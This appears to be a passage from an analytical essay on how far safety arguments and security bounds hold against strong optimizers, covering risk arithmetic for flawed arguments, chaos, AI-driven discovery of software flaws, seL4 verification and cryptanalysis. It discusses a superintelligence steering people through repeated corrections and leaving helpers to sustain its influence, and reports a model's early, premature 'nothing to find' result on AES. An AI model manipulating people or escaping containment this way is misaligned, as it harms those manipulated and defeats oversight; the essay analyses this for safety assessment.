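The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the risk calculated in a report is one in a billion. Suppose also that one in a thousand such arguments has a serious flaw, and that the risk of disaster is one in a thousand if this argument is flawed. The first term is then 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or just under one in a billion. The second is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

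The table gives this case and three variations on it.

| Case | Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report above | One in a billion | One in a thousand | One in a thousand | About one in a million |
| The report calls the disaster impossible | Zero | One in a thousand | One in a thousand | One in a million |
| Two independent arguments, both of which must fail | One in a billion | One in a million | One in a thousand | About two in a billion |
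| An optimizer finds and uses any flaw | One in a billion | One in a thousand | Certain | About one in a thousand |

Refining a calculation until its answer is zero hardly reduces the total, but adding a second, independent argument reduces it about five hundredfold. Physicists used this approach for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. They argued that any such black hole would evaporate, that one that didn't couldn't lose its electric charge, and that a stable, neutral one that could swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that we can still see. Each argument matters only if the ones before it fail. But arguments that rest on the same data or theories can fail together, and then the total in the third row of the table is too low.

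The last row is not from Ord and colleagues, who mainly considered natural hazards and accidents. If the argument in LA-602 had contained an error, the air would most likely still not have burned, because nothing in the atmosphere was searching for a gap in the argument. An attacker, however, may search for the very case that a flawed security argument overlooks, as the adversary did with KataGo. The risk if the argument is flawed can then be close to one, and the certificate justifies no more confidence than the chance that its argument is sound.

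Ord and colleagues estimate that about one argument in a thousand is flawed, based partly on retractions of biomedical papers. The raw retraction rate was about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. The true rate of flaws could be higher, because many errors never lead to a retraction. But Ord and colleagues acknowledge that biomedicine may be more prone to error than physics.

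They have a good example from physics, though. A 1999 analysis calculated a chance of less than two in a billion per year that another accelerator, at Brookhaven in New York, would create a planet-destroying form of matter. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, which is far larger than the calculated risk.

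The analysis did contain a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed after the accelerator had been running for five years. The analysis relied on the fact that natural collisions of the same kind had not destroyed the Earth. But even if such collisions did destroy planets, anyone left to consider the question would live on one that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and got an even lower risk, so the flaw was harmless.

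The same problem affects an argument in *(Don't fear) the strangelet*, a forum post that offers reassurance on the grounds that more than two thousand nuclear explosions have not ignited the atmosphere. If one had, nobody would be alive to count them. The measurements from Oak Ridge don't have this weakness, because an experimenter could have obtained an alarming result and survived to report it.

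Ord and colleagues separate three ways for an argument to fail. The theory may be inadequate, the model drawn from it may leave out something important, or someone may get the sums wrong. If these are the events that the theory (*T*), the model (*M*) and the calculation (*C*) are good enough, then

*P*(*A*) = *P*(*T*) *P*(*M* | *T*) *P*(*C*)

If the theory, model and calculation each have a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument is sound 99.7% of the time. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The paper classes Castle Bravo as a model error because of lithium-7. If Bates and Chadwick are right, that example is mistaken, which rather supports the paper's point, and the paper allows for such mistakes. Even someone who gives the paper's method only a 10% chance of being right should raise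 the report's estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

The formula's weakness is that it requires an estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed, and nobody knows how to make one. Critics also object that the method would forbid everything, because no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. The paper replies that, with no plausible mechanism either way, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. This reply works for pencils but is less help to a regulator deciding on a new technology, where the mechanism may be exactly what the model is missing.

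### How complete our physics is

The theory term, *P*(*T*), matters most for absolute bounds that rest on physical laws. A standard example of a secure bound is that no agent, however intelligent, can turn lead into gold by chemistry. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79. Chemical reactions only rearrange the electrons around nuclei, with energies of a few electron volts, while removing a proton from a nucleus takes millions of electron volts. This is true of every chemical recipe, so we don't have to examine them individually.

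However, the bound applies only to chemistry, and an agent with other equipment can get around it. In 2025, physicists at CERN, the European laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider, reported that lead nuclei passing very close to one another in the collider had lost three protons and become gold. Over four years this made about 29 trillionths of a gram. An alchemist who predicted that nobody would ever turn lead into gold would have been wrong, unless the prediction covered only work with acids and a furnace.

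The physicist Sean Carroll has made a much broader claim, that we already know all the laws governing the particles and forces in our bodies and ordinary surroundings. He doesn't include dark matter, the interior of black holes or the first moments of the universe. His argument relies on quantum field theory, the framework behind modern particle physics, which implies that if an unknown particle could affect ordinary matter, collisions between ordinary particles could also create it. Physicists have carried out enormous numbers of such collisions, so any particle they have missed must interact too weakly with ordinary matter, be too heavy or disappear too quickly to make a difference in everyday life. Sensitive experiments have also shown that any undiscovered long-range force between ordinary objects must be much weaker than gravity.

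The history of science gives reason to doubt this. A scholar in the 11th century had no idea of the physics that makes an air conditioner work, and we may not have found the real laws either. An agent that understood physics we don't know would be strongly uncontainable for us. Ord and colleagues list theories that scientists once accepted and later abandoned, such as the idea that heat is a fluid. Lord Kelvin, one of the leading physicists of the 19th century, calculated from the flow of heat out of the ground that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin left out the heat from radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered.

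The induction is weaker than it first appears, because past theories failed in different ways. Kelvin wrongly assumed that he knew every source of heat, but the conservation of energy still held. Einstein replaced Newton's mechanics, but engineers still use Newton's equations for bridges, because a new theory has to agree with the old one wherever experiments had confirmed it. The 11th-century scholar had no comparable experiments on pressure or electricity, and no argument like Carroll's that an unknown effect would already have shown up.

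But Carroll's argument depends on quantum field theory. If the theory fails somewhere in the everyday range, the reasoning about collisions may fail too, and anyone who learned physics within that framework will find it hard to estimate the chance of this. It seems reasonable to be very confident about lead and gold, and somewhat less confident that we haven't missed any everyday effect. A mathematical bound such as perfect secrecy, a property of certain ciphers, avoids this particular doubt because no discovery in physics can refute a theorem.

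Even if Carroll is entirely right, a complete set of laws would be of limited help to a safety assessor. Layzell's accidental radio receivers involved no unknown physics, and Bravo's surprising yield probably didn't either. An assessor can use known laws to rule out an outcome when a conservation law or energy balance would prevent it, as with igniting the atmosphere. Most outcomes that worry a bank or a hospital, such as a stranger reading its files, need very little energy and break no conservation law.

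### Chaos as a limit on prediction

Physics may also limit optimizers by limiting what they can foresee. Heninger and Johnson argue that no intelligence can predict a chaotic system for long. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. If *e*₀ is the initial error and *d* is the time in which errors double, the error after a time *t* is

*e*(*t*) = *e*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

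Suppose errors double every day and a forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold. The forecast then lasts about ten days, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Instruments a thousand times as precise would add only ten more days. Real weather forecasts behave roughly this way, and after about ten days they do worse than the historical averages for the same place.

A superintelligence could use better instruments and larger computers, but each improvement would help less than the last. Quantum mechanics also limits how precisely anyone can know the position and motion of a particle. In a sufficiently chaotic system, this tiny uncertainty grows until it affects things we can see. An uncertainty the width of an atom grows to a metre, a factor of about ten billion, in only 33 doublings. This limit applies to every observer and optimizer, however clever.

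Some things about a chaotic system remain predictable. A forecaster who can't predict the weather on a given day next January can still say how cold Januaries usually are, much as Ashby's physicist could predict the pressure of a gas without following its particles. Heninger and Johnson say that in some systems even the averages shift chaotically, so they can't be predicted either. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which could make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, lasting control over a person.

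Readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay replied that an agent can steer a system without predicting it. The essay had used pinball as an example of chaos, and one reader answered that an expert player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it. People also cope with the weather by building houses that suit whatever weather comes. Another reader said chaotic systems are especially steerable, since a tiny push now can produce a large change later.

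Steering does need some prediction, but only over the short time between one correction and the next. An agent that adjusts a system ten times in every doubling period lets each error grow by only about 7% before correcting it. It can then keep the system near a target for years without being able to predict what the system would do next month if left alone. Human manipulators already influence people whose thoughts they cannot predict in detail. The reply seems right to this extent, so chaos limits forecasts much more tightly than it limits what an agent can achieve. This is a problem for anyone assessing the agent, because they do have to forecast.

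Other readers pointed out that steering has limits too. The agent has to keep observing and adjusting, and an opponent who makes faster corrections can cancel its efforts without being as clever. If the agent loses its connection to a chaotic system, the errors start to double again, and its influence soon becomes as unpredictable to it as to everyone else. One reader suggested that a few days in the countryside might be enough to free a person from a machine's influence. That would not help if the machine had left behind something to keep making corrections, such as a second program or a friend it had persuaded.

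## Old software searched by stronger AI models

No law of physics rules out breaking into a computer, so defenders have to rely on what they know about the code. Much of that code stays the same for decades while the people and programs searching it improve. Old software therefore closely resembles the invented example in which a stronger optimizer found more of the same 50 working strategies.

### What Claude Mythos Preview found

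In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organizations access so that they could repair important software first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's own searches. Anthropic gave copies of the model a program and its source code, and asked them to find a security flaw. Each copy read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check.

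The oldest flaw it found was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For 27 years, anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD could have crashed it. The researchers ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total, and it produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but the researchers point out that nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. The average cost per finding, a few hundred dollars, is a fairer measure.

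Another flaw was in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to encode and decode video. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg found this flaw and several others, at a cost of about $10,000. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tests had reached the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Carlini and colleagues don't rate the flaw as critical, because they think it would be hard to use for a serious attack. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganized the code. For the next sixteen years, it was there for anyone to find.

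The maintainers of both programs understood the reports and repaired the flaws, so the model was uncontainable for them but not strongly so.

Carlini and colleagues also compared Claude Opus 4.6 with a later model, Mythos Preview, on the same code. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, though the test left out some of Firefox's other defences. In another test, they ran each model on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the crashes on a scale from one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level five on ten programs. Someone who had tested those programs with Opus 4.6 alone would have judged them much safer than they were.

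### How much of the gain came from the model

Anthropic had a commercial interest in these results, and it could not publish most of its evidence because over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired in April. Outsiders had to judge the model from other data. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests. It found a clear jump in the ability to turn a known flaw into an attack, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months.

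Epoch AI was less sure about the ability to find flaws. Twenty-one large organizations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing also offered free use of the model worth up to $100 million, so the organizations may have found more because they searched more. The security company AISLE claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it if someone has already pointed to the right code.

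Other AI tools had already searched the code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, when Mythos Preview reported five flaws in it. Four were false alarms and the fifth was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had.

Xint, which sells a rival search tool, reports that its product found all the main flaws Anthropic had described, plus five more in OpenBSD and seven more in FFmpeg. Anthropic may have already found some of these twelve and was keeping them secret until maintainers could repair them. If even one of the five in OpenBSD was new, a thousand runs by Mythos Preview had not found all of OpenBSD's flaws.

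The sceptics may well be right that Anthropic exaggerated how much better its model was at finding flaws. But that wouldn't reassure anyone who had certified the software, because if older and cheaper models could have found the same flaws, more attackers could have found them, and sooner.

### Flaws recorded, reported and repaired

Organizations around the world recorded 100,222 software flaws in 2026 up to 13 November, according to a count by the security company VulnCheck cited in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another count, slightly lower for 2026, gives 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to searches with AI. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) adds that cataloguers also entered old flaws they had missed and widened the range of software they cover. The amount of software also grows every year,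 but it doesn't double, so most of the increase must be in what people know about software rather than in the software itself.

Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) reports that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that this share has stayed stable. Since the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too. Other catalogues, which count far fewer cases, show a smaller increase or none. Greig's *Google* (2026) reports that Google's researchers had counted 141 exploited flaws by the end of August, against 127 in all of 2025. The US government's catalogue showed no increase by July.

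Anthropic publishes its own figures for open-source software. The table compares the figures that Coopersmith (2026) quoted in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, with those that Anthropic (2026) published in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
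| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The repaired share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Even more findings had not reached any maintainer. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates by November. Outside security firms had had time to review only 6,376 of them, and confirmed 94% of those as real.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. It counts only 217 repairs and traces 442 of the year's officially recorded flaws, about 0.5%, to Anthropic. Attackers had exploited two of those 442. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why the repair figures differ. The 217 are findings that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair. He also notes that VulnCheck sells data about flaws, which may explain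 its tone.

VulnCheck's other complaints are stronger. Curl's maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic and rejected 19 of those 25 as not vulnerabilities. The ledger also lists more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, nearly all marked since September. VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find the same flaw. That person could be an attacker, and as searches become cheaper, a list of unrepaired flaws is less likely to stay secret.

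### Estimating what a tester has missed

Software testers knew long before 2026 that a program can still have bugs when tests find none. They can, however, estimate how likely the next test is to find something new. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses a method from ecologists, who sample insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed.

The method uses the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose an ecologist has caught *n* insects, and *f*₁ is the number of species that appear in the catch exactly once. The probability that the next insect belongs to a species not yet seen is about

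*U* ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

The reason is that someone who had seen all the insects in the catch but one would find the last one's species new exactly when it is the only insect of its species. This is true of *f*₁ of the *n* insects, and the next insect caught should have about the same chance of being a new species.

Böhme's version treats each test input as an insect. He used a fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs by randomly changing existing files, on a library that decodes images. Two inputs belonged to the same species if they made the library follow the same path through its code and either both crashed it or neither did. After 12 hours the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once. The estimated chance that the next input would belong to a new species was therefore 447 / 63.6 million, or about seven in a million. After 24 hours it had fallen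 to about eight in ten million. No input had crashed the library, so a first crash would have counted as a new species. The chance that the next input would cause a crash could therefore be no higher than the chance that it would belong to a new species.

A related formula estimates the total number of species. If *f*₂ is the number of species seen exactly twice, the number still unseen is roughly *f*₁² / (2*f*₂). After 12 hours, the fuzzer had seen 447 paths once and 70 twice, which gave an estimate of about 1,400 unseen paths, or 6,400 in total. After 24 hours, the estimated total was about 5,200. By the end of a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. So the first estimate seems to have been about 1,000 too high, and the second was at least 190 too low. Both are respectable guesses at a number nobody could count, but anyone who relied on the second to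 certify the list as complete would have done so too soon.

When a test can only pass or fail, and it has never failed, testers can use the simpler rule of three. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ *e*^(−*np*)

This drops to 5% when *np* is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on *p* is therefore about 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher than that, a perfect record would have had less than a 5% chance. The rule also works for patients who take a drug or miles that a test car drives. For five million trials, the limit is 3 / 5,000,000, or 6 in 10 million.

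Even this number makes the testing of FFmpeg look more thorough than it was. A program can run the same line thousands of times while decoding a single video, so reaching a line five million times may amount to far fewer independent trials. Fuzzers also tend to build new inputs from old ones, which makes the trials more alike.

Even with five million independent trials, the limit would apply only to inputs drawn the way the tester drew them. A line of code might fail only when a certain 32-bit number in a file has one particular value. A random number has that value about once in 4.3 billion times, so five million random files have only about a one in 860 chance of containing it. The tester would probably see no failure and would correctly report that fewer than 6 random files in 10 million cause one. Someone who reads the code could see which value matters, put it in the file, and be certain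 of causing the failure on the first attempt, without contradicting the tester's limit.

Böhme acknowledges in a footnote that his statistical claims hold only for inputs his fuzzer could generate. The estimates are useful for deciding when to stop a particular fuzzer or whether random errors in ordinary use are likely to cause trouble. They don't limit the chance of success for a searcher that chooses its inputs after reading the code, as Mythos Preview did. Five billion random trials would lower the limit for random files a thousandfold, but a searcher that reads the code would still have a 100% chance of success.

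### Repairs that remove an option

If people can find flaws more easily, they can also repair more of them. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws for a single version of Firefox after searching it with Anthropic's models. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Google repaired 433 flaws in one Chrome update in July 2026, compared with 11 in an equivalent update a year earlier. Google's own staff had found 401 of the 433. Oracle's July update contained 1,449 repairs, up from 309.

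Each successful repair removes an option for every attacker, however capable, on every machine where it is installed. It can temporarily increase the risk to other machines, because attackers can study the repair to find the flaw. Google's researchers think attackers may find this easier than looking for new flaws. VulnCheck found that the median time between the publication of a flaw and its first use by attackers fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. A repair is also a change to the code, and changes can create new flaws, as FFmpeg's reorganization did in 2010.

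Nobody can say how many options remain after a long series of repairs. The meagre results from curl could mean that its maintainers had removed nearly all of its serious flaws, or that the various AI tools all searched in similar ways and missed the same things. KataGo's users had just as little reason to worry before an adversary tried something different.

Programmers can remove a whole class of flaws by using a memory-safe language, which prevents a program from reading or writing memory outside the areas assigned to it. The protection works even against mistakes nobody has imagined. But such languages let programmers switch the checks off where they need direct access to the machine. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a flaw in code where the checks were off, in software written in a memory-safe language to keep customers' programs apart on shared computers. The model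 could not turn the flaw into a working attack. Still, it would have been wrong to certify the software as free of such flaws based on its language alone, because the checks were off in a few places.

### The proof of the seL4 kernel

Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets a specification for every possible input. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is a small program that runs beneath all the other software on a computer and controls which memory and devices each program can use. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a proof covering about 8,700 lines of seL4's code. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and another program checked every step. The proof and the tools it required took about 20 person-years.

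The specification describes the states the kernel may be in and what each request should do to them. Klein and colleagues first defined when a state of the real program matches a state in the specification. They then proved that the kernel starts in a matching state, and that any request, whatever it contains, takes it from one matching state to another. So no sequence of requests, however long or ingenious, can take the kernel into a state that the specification forbids. They didn't have to list the requests to prove this, just as we can prove that a bishop stays on its colour without listing every game.

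Testing and ordinary use had uncovered 16 defects in the kernel's code before the proof of that code began. The proof uncovered another 144. Removing them left fewer defects for anyone to find.

The table gives the result for five things an attacker might try. The first two rows hold only if the proof's assumptions are true.

| Attacker's option | Effect of the proof |
|---|---|
| Crash the kernel, or run code inside it, with an unexpected request | Removes it for every attacker |
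| Change another program's data without permission | Removes it for every attacker, provided that somebody has set the permissions correctly |
| Learn a secret from how long an operation takes | None |
| Exploit a badly written application or a weak cipher | None inside the application, but the kernel can stop the damage from spreading |
| Make the hardware behave differently from its manual | None |

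The flaw in OpenBSD let an attacker crash the kernel by sending it a message over the network. In a system built on seL4, the software that handles such messages runs outside the kernel, and the proof doesn't cover it. An attacker might still crash that software, but the kernel would keep running. The second row depends on a further proof, which the researchers completed in 2011.

People can easily credit a proof with more than it covers. Böhme mentions a 2017 theft of $31 million in cryptocurrency. Researchers had formally verified the protocol's design, but the thief used a flaw in the code that implemented it. The seL4 proof does cover the code, and for some processors a later proof extends it to the compiled machine instructions, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. Even so, the specification may omit something that users care about.

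The developers of seL4 openly list their remaining assumptions. They assume that the processor and memory work as their manuals describe, that the start-up code and a few hundred lines of machine-level instructions are correct, and that devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are trustworthy or under control.

The assumption about hardware has already failed on some machines. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules and found that in 110 of them, repeatedly accessing some cells could change the contents of others nearby. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let an ordinary program read memory that, according to the manual, it could not access. The seL4 proof contained no errors, but it did not guarantee that the kernel's memory was protected on affected processors, and the developers had to add a workaround.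 Thompson's evolved circuit had also exploited a difference between how a chip behaves and how its manual describes it.

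## Ciphers secure against any attacker and ciphers secure against known attacks

The proof of the seL4 kernel does not cover ciphers, the mathematical methods programs use to scramble messages. Cryptographers can prove that a few ciphers reveal nothing to any attacker, however capable. Nearly all the ciphers in daily use lack such a proof, and cryptographers can say only that every known method of breaking them would take too much computation.

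### The one-time pad

The best-known unbreakable cipher is the one-time pad, which took its modern form around the end of the First World War. The sender and the receiver share a key, a secret list of random bits as long as the message. To produce the ciphertext, the sender compares the message with the key bit by bit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. The receiver recovers the message by comparing the ciphertext with the key in the same way.

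If the message is 101 and the key is 011, the ciphertext is 110. An eavesdropper who intercepts 110 can try all eight possible keys:

| Key | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 110 | 111 | 100 | 101 | 010 | 011 | 000 | 001 |

The search produces every three-bit message exactly once. All the keys are equally likely, so nothing favours one message over another.

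The mathematician Claude Shannon published the general proof in 1949. Suppose the eavesdropper gives a message *m* the probability *P*(*m*) before intercepting anything. Whatever *m* is, exactly one of the eight keys turns it into 110, so the chance of seeing 110 is ⅛ for every message and therefore ⅛ overall. By Bayes' rule,

*P*(*m* | 110) = *P*(*m*) × ⅛ ÷ ⅛ = *P*(*m*)

If a cipher has what Shannon called perfect secrecy, an eavesdropper who was 60% sure of the message before seeing the ciphertext is still 60% sure afterwards. This bound is absolute, and proving it doesn't require a list of possible attacks.

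The bound applies only to reading the message. An attacker can still see the message's length and timing. If the attacker changes the ciphertext from 110 to 111, the receiver will read 100 instead of 101 and have no way to notice. The one-time pad is therefore narrow for someone worried about eavesdropping, but not for someone worried about forgery.

The proof requires a key that is random, secret, and used only once. Suppose the sender reuses the key 011 for the message 001, which gives the ciphertext 010. The eavesdropper can compare the two ciphertexts, 110 and 010, and see that they differ only in their first bit. The key cancels out in this comparison, so the messages, 101 and 001, must also differ only in their first bit. That leaves 8 possible pairs of messages out of 64. With long messages in ordinary language, knowing where they differ can be enough to work out both.

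In the 1940s, Soviet printers issued thousands of pages of one-time pad key twice, which eventually let American and British codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 Soviet messages. Shannon's theorem still held, because it applies only to key that is secret and never reused. An attacker can also get around the theorem by stealing the key or bribing someone who has it.

Perfect secrecy also requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, as Shannon proved. If the key had only two bits, an eavesdropper could try all four keys, get at most four of the eight messages, and rule out the rest. Two people who want to exchange a gigabyte in perfect secrecy must therefore already share a gigabyte of key.

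### Security that depends on the attacker's budget

Most ciphers avoid this burden by reusing a short key. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's internet traffic, has a version with a 128-bit key. An attacker who knows one message and its ciphertext can test a guessed key almost instantly, and if the message is long enough, only the right key will pass. But there are 2¹²⁸ keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

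Cryptographers rate a computationally secure cipher by its fastest known attack, so a strength of 128 bits means that this attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. The rating is accurate only if nobody has a much faster attack.

Mathematicians haven't been able to prove such an assumption. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Checking a guessed key is quick, so if P and NP were the same, finding the key would be quick too. A proof that a cipher with short keys resists every fast attack as its keys grow would therefore also prove that P and NP differ. That question was still open in November 2026, when Brunner, Demaine and colleagues assumed "P ≠ NP" in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026).

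Even a proof that P and NP differ would not be enough to show that a cipher is secure. A cipher has to be hard to break for almost every key, but a problem may be hard in its worst cases and easy in most others.

### Ciphers that turned out weaker than their ratings

The security rating of SIKE, a method for agreeing on a key over an open network, fell sharply in July 2022. Its designers wanted it to resist quantum computers, which could break many current methods if somebody built a large enough one. They meant the smallest proposed version to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key. They based SIKE on an idea from 2011 and entered it in a competition held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2017. NIST advanced it to a fourth round in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke the smallest version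 in about an hour on a single processor core.

The attack drew on a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, fourteen years before anyone proposed the scheme. SIKE's designers were experts, but they had not connected the theorem with their own problem. Once someone made the connection, they could confirm that the attack worked by running it.

AI models have since begun to find such attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a candidate in a later NIST competition. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message. Experts had reviewed it over two rounds and two years. The model needed about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in the field.

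The attack roughly halves HAWK's strength in bits. For HAWK-256, a small version the designers had offered as a challenge, the expected number of steps fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack. The designers could restore the old strength by doubling the size of the keys, but that would reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction.

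As with SIKE, the ideas behind the attack were already available. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if a certain mathematical feature could be found efficiently, but they had left open whether it could. The model contributed by applying known tools more thoroughly. It nearly missed the result, because one of the two copies investigating the central idea rejected it as infeasible before the other made it work.

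The same publication describes an attack on a shortened form of AES. The cipher scrambles its input in ten similar rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to judge the full version's security margin. Mythos Preview made the best attack of its type on seven rounds between 200 and 800 times faster, a modest advance on work from 2013. The attack still takes about 2⁸⁹ steps and requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice. Encrypting that many at a billion per second would take more than a quadrillion years.

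At first the model would not seriously attempt the problem. It reported finding nothing in AES "because there's nothing easy to find", and it made progress only after a researcher told it to expect a hard search. If the researcher had accepted the first report, it could have been mistaken for further evidence that the cipher was strong.

| Scheme | Cheapest attack before | Cheapest attack after | What the attack leaves standing |
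|---|---|---|---|
| SIKE, smallest version | Designed to match a 128-bit AES key | One hour on one processor core | Nothing at the proposed sizes |
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ steps | 2³⁸ steps | Larger versions, at reduced strength |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 200 to 800 times slower than the new attack | About 2⁸⁹ steps | The full cipher and, in practice, the shortened one |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁸⁶ steps and 2⁹⁸ messages | Under an hour on a desktop computer and under 2³⁰ messages | The full cipher |

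LEA is a cipher for small devices. The LEA result was preliminary in July, but it shows that an attack can go from infeasible to practical in a single step. It is easier to trust than the AES result, because Anthropic's researchers could choose a random key and watch the attack recover it. Nobody can run the attack on AES, so two of the researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct.

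A cipher can also become easier to break without any fundamentally new mathematics. RSA, a method for exchanging keys and signing messages, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a large number. Researchers factored a 512-bit challenge number in 1999, a 768-bit one in 2009 and an 829-bit one in 2020. All three teams used versions of the number field sieve, but the later teams had faster computers and better software. Cryptographers already regard 1,024-bit keys as too weak, and current systems generally use keys of at least 2,048 bits.

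### Three failed hypotheses about running time

Cryptographers often prove that breaking a cipher would require solving a mathematical problem that many people have tried and failed to solve quickly. The proof leaves open whether a quick solution exists. Researchers who study the speed of algorithms rely on similar assumptions, several of which failed in the autumn of 2026.

One hypothesis concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as 8, −3 and −5 do. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. Another concerned all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two places on a map. The textbook method takes about *n*³ steps for *n* places. Decades of work had improved on these methods only slightly, and researchers adopted the hypotheses that nobody could reduce either exponent.

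Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

If we ignore the fixed overheads of each method, the new algorithm for 3SUM saves a factor of *n*^0.0008. For a list of a billion numbers, this reduces the work by less than 2%. Halving the work would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. The algorithm therefore does not threaten programs that depend on 3SUM being slow. But it contradicts the hypothesis that no such reduction was possible, which researchers had used to explain why they could not find faster algorithms for many other problems.

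The algorithm adapts a 1982 method that builds on a 1981 identity. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. They also point out that proofs linking one problem to another can transfer fast methods as well as provide evidence of hardness. Researchers had proved that a fast method for a certain problem about triangles in networks would give fast methods for 3SUM and shortest paths, and they took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. When researchers found a fast method for a version of it, the same proofs gave faster methods for all the problems they had linked.

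Brunner and colleagues describe a similar failure. The problem 3SAT asks whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every choice takes about 2^*n* steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999 allowed that someone might reduce the exponent to a fixed fraction of *n*, but no further than some limit above zero. In October and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released algorithms whose exponent, leaving out a constant, is

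*n* × log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*)

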